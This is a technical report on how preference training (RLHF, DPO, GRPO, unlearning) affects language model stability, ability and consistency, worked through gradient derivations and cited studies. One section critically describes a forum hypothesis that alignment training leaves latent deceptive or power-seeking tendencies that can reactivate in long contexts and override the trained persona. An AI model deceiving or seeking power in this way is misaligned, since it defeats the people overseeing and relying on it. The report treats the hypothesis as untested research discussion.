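# Does Preference Training Destabilise Language Models or Make Them Less Coherent?

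## Preference training and the three claims in the question

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which developers make some outputs more likely at the expense of others. The preferred outputs may be answers that human raters picked from a pair, or solutions to a mathematics problem that passed an automatic check. ChatGPT popularised the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and almost every chat assistant since has been trained with some version of it.

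Earlier training stages only give a language model text to imitate, but preference training also penalises the outputs that lose a comparison. A recurring worry is that penalising them might make the training run unstable, reduce the model's skill, or make its answers less coherent, especially in long conversations. People often treat these three harms as one, but they need different evidence. Knowing what the training does to a model helps explain why.

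### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, and because the probabilities always add up to one, lowering one token's probability raises the combined probability of the others. Software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

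The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, *T* is the answer's length in tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position *t*, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer's tokens before it. π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a distribution over possible answers. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives a very small number, so researchers usually work with its logarithm.

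All the text that can influence the next token (the instructions, any documents, the earlier turns, the answer so far) must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. An early mistake stays in the window and affects every later token, which is one reason long contexts are a hard test.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them. A loss function measures how badly the model is doing on a batch of data. The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training software moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. The gradient norm is the gradient's length as a vector. Engineers watch it because a sudden jump means that one batch could change the parameters by an unusually large amount.

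### From pretraining to preference training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The resulting "base" model has absorbed a great deal but only continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush and then ran on into a jumble about internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

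Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It uses essentially the same loss as pretraining, but the text consists of example answers to instructions. SFT lowers the probability of everything the examples leave out only because probabilities sum to one, whereas preference training adds a term to the loss that directly lowers the probability of particular bad answers.

Post-training datasets have grown a lot. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe, the standard one around the time of ChatGPT's release, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT and then on the order of 100,000 prompts for each of the two steps of RLHF. Tülu 3, whose developers published the whole recipe, used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and a final round of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Lambert treats that last round as a separate stage,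 reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this report, "preference training" includes that stage because the question concerns penalised outputs, and the stage, like training on preferences, makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

The order of the stages is no longer fixed either. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second round of each. Several developers now train a set of specialist models with reinforcement learning and distil them into a single final model. This complicates comparisons of a model before and after preference training, because many recent models have no single point that separates the two.

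### What the training optimises

In classic RLHF, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will pick. The language model then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

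The first part is the average reward *r* over prompts *x* from a dataset *D* and answers *y* that the model samples; θ stands for the model's parameters. The second part is the KL penalty. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and prevents a collapse onto a few high-reward answers. So the designers of RLHF already expected some of the harm that the worry is about and included the penalty to limit it.

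Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to do without the reward model. The objective above has a known best solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where *Z(x)* is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for *r* expresses the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. *Z(x)* depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another to the same prompt. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

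$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The average is over a dataset of preference pairs, each with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is a score for one response, and their difference is the margin.

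The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the margin, which is the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. Lambert counts this among DPO's core issues. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both scores are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, if the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 5, the margin becomes 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The margin and loss are the same if the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected response's falls by 15.

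The gradient of the loss pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Its weight shrinks as the margin in favour of the chosen response grows, from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and under 0.01 at a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues, who invented the method, report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate. This is early evidence that pushing down the probability of text without any limit is dangerous.

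The other method that matters most here is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. It simplifies an older algorithm, PPO, by dropping the extra network that PPO needs to estimate how good an answer ought to be. Instead the model samples a group of *G* answers to the same question, each answer receives a reward, and the advantage of answer *i* is

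$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Often, a program checks each answer and assigns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

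If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. The advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. (The standard deviation here is computed with *G* in the denominator, the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out; using *G* − 1 gives advantages of +2.47 and −0.35.) If seven answers are right and one is wrong, the signs flip and the wrong answer gets −2.65. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

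Two details of GRPO are relevant to the worry. In the basic version, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so training on a wrong solution lowers the probability of its correct opening steps along with that of the mistake. Also, although the advantages sum to zero, their effects on the network don't cancel, because they apply to different pieces of text. GRPO restrains updates with a KL term in the loss and a clipping rule, which limits the gain from moving a token's probability far from its value when the model produced the answer.

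### Three claims that need different evidence

The question of whether preference training "destabilises" a model covers at least these:

- The optimisation becomes unstable. Gradient norms spike, the reward collapses, or the model starts to emit gibberish partway through a run. The evidence lies in training logs.
- The model loses ability. Training finishes in good order, but the model does worse at things it could do before, a cost often called the alignment tax. The evidence is a set of test scores from before and after.
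- Answers and reasoning become less consistent, especially over long contexts. Average scores can hide this completely. The evidence has to come from repeated and varied trials of the same task.

Each of the three claims can be true while the others are false. A training run can be unstable and still produce a good model, because engineers can go back to a saved checkpoint and resume. Lambert quotes the developers of Olmo 3, a fully open model, as saying that the final reinforcement learning runs for their 32-billion-parameter version took about five days, including at least one day that went to "stability issues" (which may include hardware faults as well as optimisation problems). The developers later continued their best run for another 21 days and released the improved model.

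A model can lose ability without any spike or divergence in training. Lambert also quotes a 2023 note from Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that DPO improved its models in human preference evaluations but lowered their benchmark scores. The DPO loss is computed only on the preference pairs, so if they contain little mathematics, the loss can fall smoothly while mathematical skill decays. Penalising responses does not always reduce ability, however. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO used negative advantages throughout and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of grade-school problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems.

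Consistency is distinct from ability. Suppose two agents each complete 50% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same half and fails on the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task at every attempt. Their accuracy is identical, but anyone relying on them would soon notice the difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much more. Because the released models differ in many ways, the comparison can't attribute anything to preference training, but it does establish that accuracy or reliability can change without the other. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a model can make fewer errors overall while a larger share of its remaining errors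 is inconsistent from one attempt to the next.

The reverse happens as well. A model that has collapsed into repeating one phrase agrees with itself perfectly.

### What "internal coherence" can mean in a test

Talk of a model's coherence tends to float free of any measurement. Four versions of the idea can be tested.

The simplest measure is agreement between repeated attempts. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute the share of successes $\hat{p}$, and score the task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0, so the two imaginary agents above would be at opposite ends of the scale. They also check whether an agent takes the same kinds of action in the same order on each run. Variation in the path is less clearly a fault than variation in success, since two correct proofs of the same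 theorem may have almost no lines in common. Rabanser and colleagues accept that evaluators may leave this measure out for creative work.

A model is consistent across rewordings if it gives the same answer when a question is phrased differently but means the same thing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that, on average, models gave a single consistent answer to 70–85% of questions across paraphrases, and two or more different answers to the rest. A fair amount of inconsistency is therefore normal, and finding it in a preference-trained model does not by itself show that preference training caused it. Rabanser and colleagues use a cruder measure, the ratio of accuracy on paraphrased prompts to accuracy on the originals. A model could score a perfect 1 while getting different questions right in each version. *Position* (2026), which argues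 that developers should train for self-consistency directly, extends the idea from paraphrases to other changes that ought to make no difference, such as misleading cues, irrelevant facts about the user and the length of the prompt.

High agreement between responses does not guarantee quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar in meaning 20 responses per prompt from 42 models were, using sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. Average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same prompt and 0.78 between responses to a prompt and responses to its paraphrases. On open-ended requests, where many different answers would be fine, similarity this high looks more like a lack of variety than a strength. A consistency test is most informative on questions that have a right answer, with accuracy reported next to it.

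The version closest to users' complaint that a model "loses the thread" concerns its use of information from far back in the context. A tester places a fact or an instruction early in the window, adds a varying amount of other text, and then sets a task that depends on the early fact or instruction. If performance drops as the distance grows, the model has a long-context weakness. To attribute that weakness to preference training, the tester also needs the same measurement from before that stage, because a base model that saw few long documents in pretraining may fail in the same way.

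Researchers can check whether training preserves a model's internal representations. They locate where the network stores a given fact, or find a direction in its activations that separates true statements from false ones, and then see whether the same structure exists after training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) describes such a comparison between base models and their post-trained versions. Both versions stored the same knowledge in similar locations, and their truthfulness directions were similar enough that the direction from one model could be used to steer the other. The direction associated with refusing requests had changed. This is roughly the pattern one would hope for, because the targeted behaviour changed while the more general representations stayed mostly the same. But post-training includes SFT as well as preference training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the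 effect of penalties, and a model can retain a representation without still making good use of it.

### The suppression hypothesis

Some people hold a much stronger view than any of the three claims. They think penalising an output never removes the pattern that produces it. In their view, the pattern persists inside the network, cut off from the behaviour that training rewards, and the model ends up with parts that conflict.

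*Repression Induced Fragmentation in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states this view in the terms its supporters tend to use. It argues that alignment training makes "bad" outputs such as deception or power-seeking very improbable but does not erase them, and that they remain as latent tendencies, "a kind of synthetic unconscious". On this account, a longer context, a jump in capability or contradictory instructions can give these tendencies room to reactivate and temporarily override the trained persona, and stronger suppression makes them denser and harder to detect. The post's proposed remedy is "integration", in which the model puts its conflicting drives into words before it answers.

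The post illustrates the belief but is not evidence for it. The forum's moderators attached a notice citing their rule against work that relies heavily on language models. The author reports prompt experiments with 10 to 15 trials per condition, scored by hand by one person, but did not train any model with and without penalties. To the author's credit, the post lists results that would count against the idea, such as large controlled comparisons in which suppression beats integration, and probes of the network that find no such persistent structures.

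The claim about persistence is easy to accept, because a softmax never assigns a probability of zero and the best solution to the RLHF objective only reweights what the reference model could already produce. The findings on stored knowledge also support it. But persistence doesn't imply fragmentation. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose instead that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The other characters could remain in the network on this account too, but discouraging them in training need not make them stronger.

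The suppression hypothesis is distinctive in predicting that stronger penalties backfire. If developers strengthen the penalty while keeping the starting model and the data fixed, the model's behaviour should become less consistent, most of all in long contexts. A model that only retains the penalised outputs at low probability would not meet this prediction.

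## Theory: what happens when an output's probability is pushed down

The suppression hypothesis predicts that stronger penalties on an output will backfire. Part of a penalty's effect can be derived mathematically, because every penalty acts on the model's output through the softmax function. The derivation gives some support to the worry that probability will shift to unintended outputs, but much less to the idea that penalties make gradients explode.

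### One update on four tokens

Let $z_i$ be the logit of token *i* and $p_i$ its probability. The log-probability of a token *y* is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

and its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_y & \text{if } i = y \\ -p_i & \text{if } i \neq y \end{cases}$$

To penalise *y*, training moves the logits a step in the opposite direction. With a step of size η, the logit of *y* falls by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and the logit of every other token *i* rises by $\eta p_i$. Among these other tokens, the logits of those that were already most likely therefore rise the most.

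Take four tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and a step of size 1. Penalising the 0.05 token lowers its logit by 0.95 and raises the others by 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10. Penalising the 0.60 token lowers its logit by 0.40 and raises the others by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Before | After penalising the 0.05 token | After penalising the 0.60 token |
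|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Penalising the 0.05 token lowers its probability by less than 0.04 but raises that of the most likely token, which starts at 0.60, by almost 0.11. The rest of the increase comes from the two tokens in between, which were not penalised. Two more such steps raise the most likely token to 0.81 and then 0.90. Penalising the 0.60 token instead raises the probability of all three other tokens.

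A simple rule covers both cases when the steps are small. A token's log-probability changes by the change in its own logit minus the average change across all the logits, weighted by probability. That average is $\eta(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y)$, so a token *i* other than *y* gains probability when

$$p_i + p_y > \sum_j p_j^2$$

The right-hand side is 0.435 here. If *y* is the 0.05 token, only the 0.60 token meets the condition. If *y* is the 0.60 token, every other token does.

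Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier with fixed input features, the penalised label always loses probability and the most likely of the other labels always gains it. They also describe unproven trends in which labels with intermediate probabilities tend to lose probability, and lose more when the distribution is peaked or the penalised label is already unlikely.

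Their numerical example has 50 labels, a few of which hold most of the probability. Penalising the most likely label moves its probability to the other likely ones, but penalising a label with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 moves probability to the most likely label and lowers all the others, including the other likely ones. The effect was stronger with 1,000 labels, and a language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these cases in a softmax classifier with no neural network, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

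The source of the rejected responses therefore matters. Responses written by a person or another model probably contain many tokens that are unlikely under the model being trained, which is the bad case. Responses sampled from the model itself consist mostly of likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason why DPO tends to work better on a model's own samples, though even those contain some unlikely tokens.

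Squeezing also makes repeated attempts agree more often, which runs against the suppression hypothesis. The chance that two independent draws from a distribution give the same token is $\sum_j p_j^2$. In the example, penalising the 0.05 token raises this chance from 0.44 to 0.55, whereas penalising the 0.60 token lowers it to 0.36.

### A gradient with a ceiling, a log-probability without a floor

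How large can the gradient of a penalty get? The squared length of the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the logits is

$$(1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j^2 \;\le\; 2(1-p_y)^2$$

because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to $1 - p_y$, and the sum of their squares can't exceed the square of their sum. The length is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$, and never more than √2, about 1.41. In the example it is 1.16 for the 0.05 token and 0.48 for the 0.60 token. Penalising a token does not by itself make this gradient explode, however unlikely the token becomes.

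The push from a penalty also doesn't fade. When a model imitates an example, the target's probability approaches 1, so the factor $1-p_y$ approaches zero and the push fades. A penalty moves the token's probability toward zero, where the gradient is largest, and the log-probability can keep falling without limit. Over the three steps on the 0.05 token, its log-probability falls by 1.38, then 1.56, then 1.71. This steady drift is dangerous because the token soon stops appearing in the model's output, but each further penalty still shifts the other logits, along with weights that the model uses for everything else.

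Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, seem to contradict this. They argue that DPO is unstable because its gradient for the rejected response goes to infinity as that response's probability, $\pi_l$, goes to zero. They take the derivative with respect to the probability, and it grows like $\pi_l^{\beta - 1}$, which does go to infinity when β is below 1. But training adjusts a model's parameters, which determine the probability through the logits. For a single-token response, taking the derivative with respect to the logits instead multiplies it by about $\pi_l$, so it shrinks like $\pi_l^{\beta}$. The infinite derivative therefore doesn't imply a spike in the gradients that the training software applies.

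The ceiling of √2 has limits of its own. Training changes weights, and the gradient with respect to a weight depends on all the layers between that weight and the logits. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, prove a version of the bound for GRPO that includes those layers. For a single token with probability *p*, the gradient $\delta_\ell$ with respect to the activations at layer ℓ satisfies

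$$\|\delta_\ell\| \;\le\; \Big(\prod_{j>\ell} d_j\Big)\, |w|\, \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

Here $d_j$ is the most that layer *j* can amplify a signal. If 30 layers each amplify by 10%, they amplify by a factor of about 17 together. The weight *w* depends on the reinforcement learning method, and in GRPO it has two parts that can become large:

- The advantage, multiplied by the importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced the answer. If a token had a probability of 0.001 then and has 0.02 now, the ratio is 20. The clipping rule switches a penalty off once the ratio has fallen far enough, but it puts no upper limit on the ratio of a penalised token.
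- The KL term, which is β times the reference model's probability divided by the current one, minus β. If β is 0.01 and the current probability is a thousandth of the reference model's, this comes to about 10. It pulls the token back up, so the safeguard against drift can produce a large gradient of its own.

A batch also contains many thousands of tokens whose gradients add up or interfere. Yang and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training on logic puzzles. The gradient norm over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$, as the formula suggests, so unlikely tokens dominated the updates. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after a step, although the update was supposed to raise all of them. This is a result of interference rather than explosion. Unlikely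 tokens dominate whether the update rewards or penalises them, because the factor $1-p$ is the same in both cases.

### Gradient ascent and how to slow it down

The purest case of a penalty comes from machine unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget particular data. The simplest method is gradient ascent: take the ordinary training loss on the unwanted text and increase it. Equivalently, minimise

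$$L_{\mathrm{GA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This loss has no minimum, because the log-probability can fall without limit, and its gradient does not weaken as the model forgets the text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) attribute what they call catastrophic collapse to these properties: the model loses its general usefulness and produces gibberish.

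Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is the DPO loss with the chosen response deleted:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big)\Big]$$

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

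which is 1 at the start, when the model equals its reference. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.54 once the log-probability of the text has fallen by 10, and 0.013 once it has fallen by 50. As β approaches zero the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

Suppose that a full-strength step always lowers the log-probability by 1. A thousand steps of gradient ascent then lower it by 1,000, while a thousand steps of NPO with β at 0.1 lower it by about 53. Zhang and colleagues prove the general pattern for binary logistic regression. After *t* steps of gradient ascent, the parameters have moved a distance proportional to *t*. NPO still diverges, but exponentially more slowly, with the distance growing only like log(1 + *ct*) for some constant *c*. The proof assumes that the inputs to be forgotten are nearly orthogonal, meaning that a step on one hardly affects the others. Sentences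 in the same language don't meet this condition.

The results with a real model were nevertheless consistent with the theorem. Zhang and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-chat facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove some of those facts. Under gradient ascent, performance on everything else quickly dropped to zero. Only NPO combined with ordinary training on the facts to be kept made the model forget 10% of the authors while largely preserving its usefulness. Giving more weight to the facts to be kept even improved the forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on those facts preserves sentence structure while the penalty removes the specific facts to be forgotten. If they are right, a model needs training on good text while it unlearns bad text, and preference training usually provides some of this through the chosen responses.

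### The brake in DPO

DPO has a similar brake. Writing *m* for the margin, Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of its loss as

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The brake is the weight σ(−*m*), which shrinks as the margin grows.

NPO's weight depends on how far the rejected response's probability has fallen, whereas DPO's weight depends only on the gap between the two responses. If β is 0.1 and training has lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 60 and the rejected one's by 70, the margin after scaling by β is only 1, so DPO's weight is still 0.27. NPO's weight on the same rejected response would be about 0.002. DPO's weighting limits how far the two responses move apart, but it doesn't stop them from falling together.

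Reinforcement learning on fresh samples limits the downward push in a different way. It can only penalise answers that the model produces, so the average penalty on an answer is proportional to that answer's probability. An answer that has become a thousand times rarer receives a thousandth as many penalties. This protection weakens when the training software reuses old samples, which is also when importance ratios move away from 1.

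### When the chosen response falls too

Why would the two responses fall together, when the loss pushes one of them up? Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace it to an overlap between their gradients, which they call gradient entanglement. The derivation takes three lines. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. One DPO step on a pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where *C* is a positive number that combines the step size, β and the weight. To a first approximation, a log-probability changes by the inner product of its gradient with this movement:

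$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\,\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product of two vectors is large when they are long and point the same way. The chosen response loses probability when $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle > \|g_w\|^2$, which means that pushing the rejected response down lowers the chosen response's probability more than pushing the chosen response up raises it.

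Suppose that $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2, their inner product is 1.5, and *C* is 1. The chosen log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one by 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Both responses become less likely, but the margin in log-probability grows by 2, so the loss falls. If the inner product were 0.5, the changes would be +0.5 and −3.5, which is what the developer wanted. If the chosen gradient is the longer one, both responses can become more likely, including the one the model was trained to avoid.

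Since an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the chosen response's probability can fall only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that it often does. One reason may be the factor $1-p$, which makes gradients longer for tokens with low probability. A longer response also has more tokens contributing to its gradient.

The inner product depends on which tokens the two responses have in common. Yuan and colleagues prove that it is negative when each response is a single token, the hidden states are frozen, and the initial distribution is spread evenly over a set of candidate tokens. The chosen response then becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. But the chosen response can also become less likely when the responses differ in one word and then continue identically, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and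 "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". After the first word, training raises the probability of "sentiment" in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical context. These effects mostly cancel, but the net effect is a decrease if the model was less sure of the shared words after the rejected opening, which the theorem assumes. The chosen response loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

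They tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small, an early, very small language model, on sentiment labels in these formats. The chosen response became more likely only when it was a single token. Its probability fell more when it shared a long ending with the rejected response than when it shared a short one.

The same algebra points to a remedy. If the loss multiplies the chosen gradient by $d_w$ and the rejected one by $d_l$, the chosen response rises as long as

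$$\langle g_w, g_l \rangle < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\, \|g_w\|^2$$

In the example with an inner product of 1.5, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls at any ratio $d_w/d_l$ between 1.5 and 2.67. At a ratio of 2, with $d_l$ at 1, the chosen response changes by +0.5 and the rejected one by −1. Several variants of DPO add an imitation term on the chosen response, which raises $d_w$ without weakening the penalty $d_l$ on the rejected one. This suggests that the fall of the chosen response depends on the balance between the two pushes and is not an inevitable result of penalising a response.

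### Which pairs cause displacement

The probability of the chosen response can fall even while the loss improves. The standard term for this is likelihood displacement, from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024). The paper examines which preference pairs cause it and where the probability goes.

Their analysis looks at the last stage of the network. For any text so far, the network computes a vector **h**, the hidden embedding. Each token *z* in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of $W_z$ and **h**. When both responses are single tokens, a DPO step moves **h** in the direction $W_{+} - W_{-}$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. The logit of any token *z* therefore changes in proportion to

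$$\langle W_z,\; W_{+} - W_{-} \rangle$$

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−2, 0.5) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves **h** along (1, −0.5). This changes the logit of "Never" by −2.25, that of "No" by −1, and that of "Yes" by +1. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but "Yes" has gained on both. The step also updates the token vectors themselves, which favours "No", so displacement isn't inevitable. Razin and colleagues observed this reversal in real models. In their account, it happens because subtracting two similar vectors removes much of what they share, which here was the meaning the developer wanted to keep.

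For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues condense this into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen response and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

If $H_w$ is (2, 0) and $H_l$ is (3, 1), the score is 6 − 4 = 2, which predicts displacement. If $H_l$ is instead (1, 2), the score is 2 − 4 = −2, which predicts no displacement. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It also takes much less compute, because a developer can score a whole dataset by running each pair through the model once, without training on it.

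The score simplifies the exact theorem, in which each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to one because most were positive in the models and datasets they checked. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive too, so the raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version to filter data.

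Ren and Sutherland proposed that the squeezing effect explains likelihood displacement, but Razin and colleagues argue that it can't do so in the setting where Ren and Sutherland proved the effect. In the four-token example, suppose that the 0.10 token is the chosen response and the 0.05 token is the rejected one, in the same context. Pushing one up and the other down shifts the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities, but with opposite signs, so those shifts cancel exactly. A step of size 1 raises the chosen logit by 1 and lowers the rejected one by 1. The new probabilities are 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02. The chosen token's probability has more than doubled, and the likeliest token's has fallen, whereas the squeezing effect would have raised it.

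Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation for identical contexts but hold that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. Two answers to the same prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ, so the exact cancellation doesn't apply to most of a long response. But the contexts remain related after that token, and the other two theories rely on hidden embeddings staying similar. All three mechanisms can operate in one training run, so measurement is needed to find which accounts for most of the displacement in a given dataset.

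They also disagree about where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland say it goes to the most likely tokens, while Razin and colleagues say it goes to tokens aligned with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Yan and colleagues expect it to spread over responses that don't appear in the training pairs. In their simulation, a small network picked from ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten never appeared in a pair. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained. The effect was mildest when both the chosen and the rejected responses started out likely. Because the simulation had only two unseen responses, it gives little evidence about which unseen text a language model would favour.

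### Assumptions behind the derivations

Each result simplifies training in a different way. Ren and Sutherland fix the features and train only the last layer. Razin and colleagues treat every hidden embedding as a free parameter, although in a real network all the embeddings depend on the same weights. Yuan and colleagues analyse a single small step, which does not guarantee what happens over thousands. *ECHO* (2026) gives an example of what these simplifications can miss. It traces one kind of collapse to a shift in hidden states that chosen and rejected responses share, so the shift hardly affects the margin.

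The derivations also assume plain gradient descent. Most developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. A mechanism that slows training by shrinking every gradient at once may therefore have less effect than the formulas suggest, although it still shifts weight from finished examples to unfinished ones.

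Equations that use a response's total log-probability also don't show how a change is spread across its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that much of the measured displacement comes from a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. A chosen response whose log-probability has fallen by 20 might have become slightly less likely at every word, or it might contain two words that the model would now almost never write. These two changes could have quite different effects on what the model produces.

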